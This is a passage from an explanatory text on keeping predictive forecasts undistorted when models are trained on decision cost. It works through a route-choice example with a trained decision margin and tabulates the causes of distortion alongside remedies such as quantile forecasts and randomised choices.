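For example, the driver can keep the least-squares line and take the variable route whenever its forecast is below the fixed route's price plus a margin. Training on decision cost could set this margin to 2. At the original price of 3, the threshold is 5. The forecasts of 0.2 and 3.4 fall below it and those of 6.6 and 9.8 above it, so the driver takes the right route every time. These decisions are as good as those from the best decision-trained line, and the forecasts are still the least-squares ones.

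The margin also works if the toll raises the price to 5, but not if the price rises to 8. The threshold is then 10, so the driver takes the variable route at x = 3 and pays 12, and the average regret is 1. Without a margin, the average regret would be zero. The margin still has to be retrained when the problem changes, but it is a single visible number, and retraining it doesn't change the forecasts.

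The best way to keep a forecast honest depends on why training would distort it.

| Cause | Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many forecasts tie | Add a little squared error | The right amount needs testing |
| The model is too simple | Use a richer model or a trained margin | More data, or a margin that suits only one problem |
| The optimizer needs more than an average | Forecast a quantile or a whole distribution | A distribution is harder to learn |
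| A plan might break a constraint | Forecast the range and put the safety margin in the rule | Someone has to choose the margin |
| An opponent responds | Plan for the response | The response may be unknown, or the commitment not credible |
| Decisions determine the data | Choose at random in a few cases | Some people get a worse decision |

A trained rule can't recover information that the forecast has lost, such as whether the morning was clear or cloudy when both get the same rain forecast. Giving the rule the original features would fix this, but the rule could then make decisions without using the forecast. The forecast would remain undistorted but wouldn't explain the decision. JD.com's network, which has a separate demand forecast, is partly like this.

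If a forecast is only partly calibrated, the decision rule can also add caution, as in the approach of Kiyani and colleagues. Any loss from the extra caution is then visible in the user's decision, and everyone else can still use the forecast.
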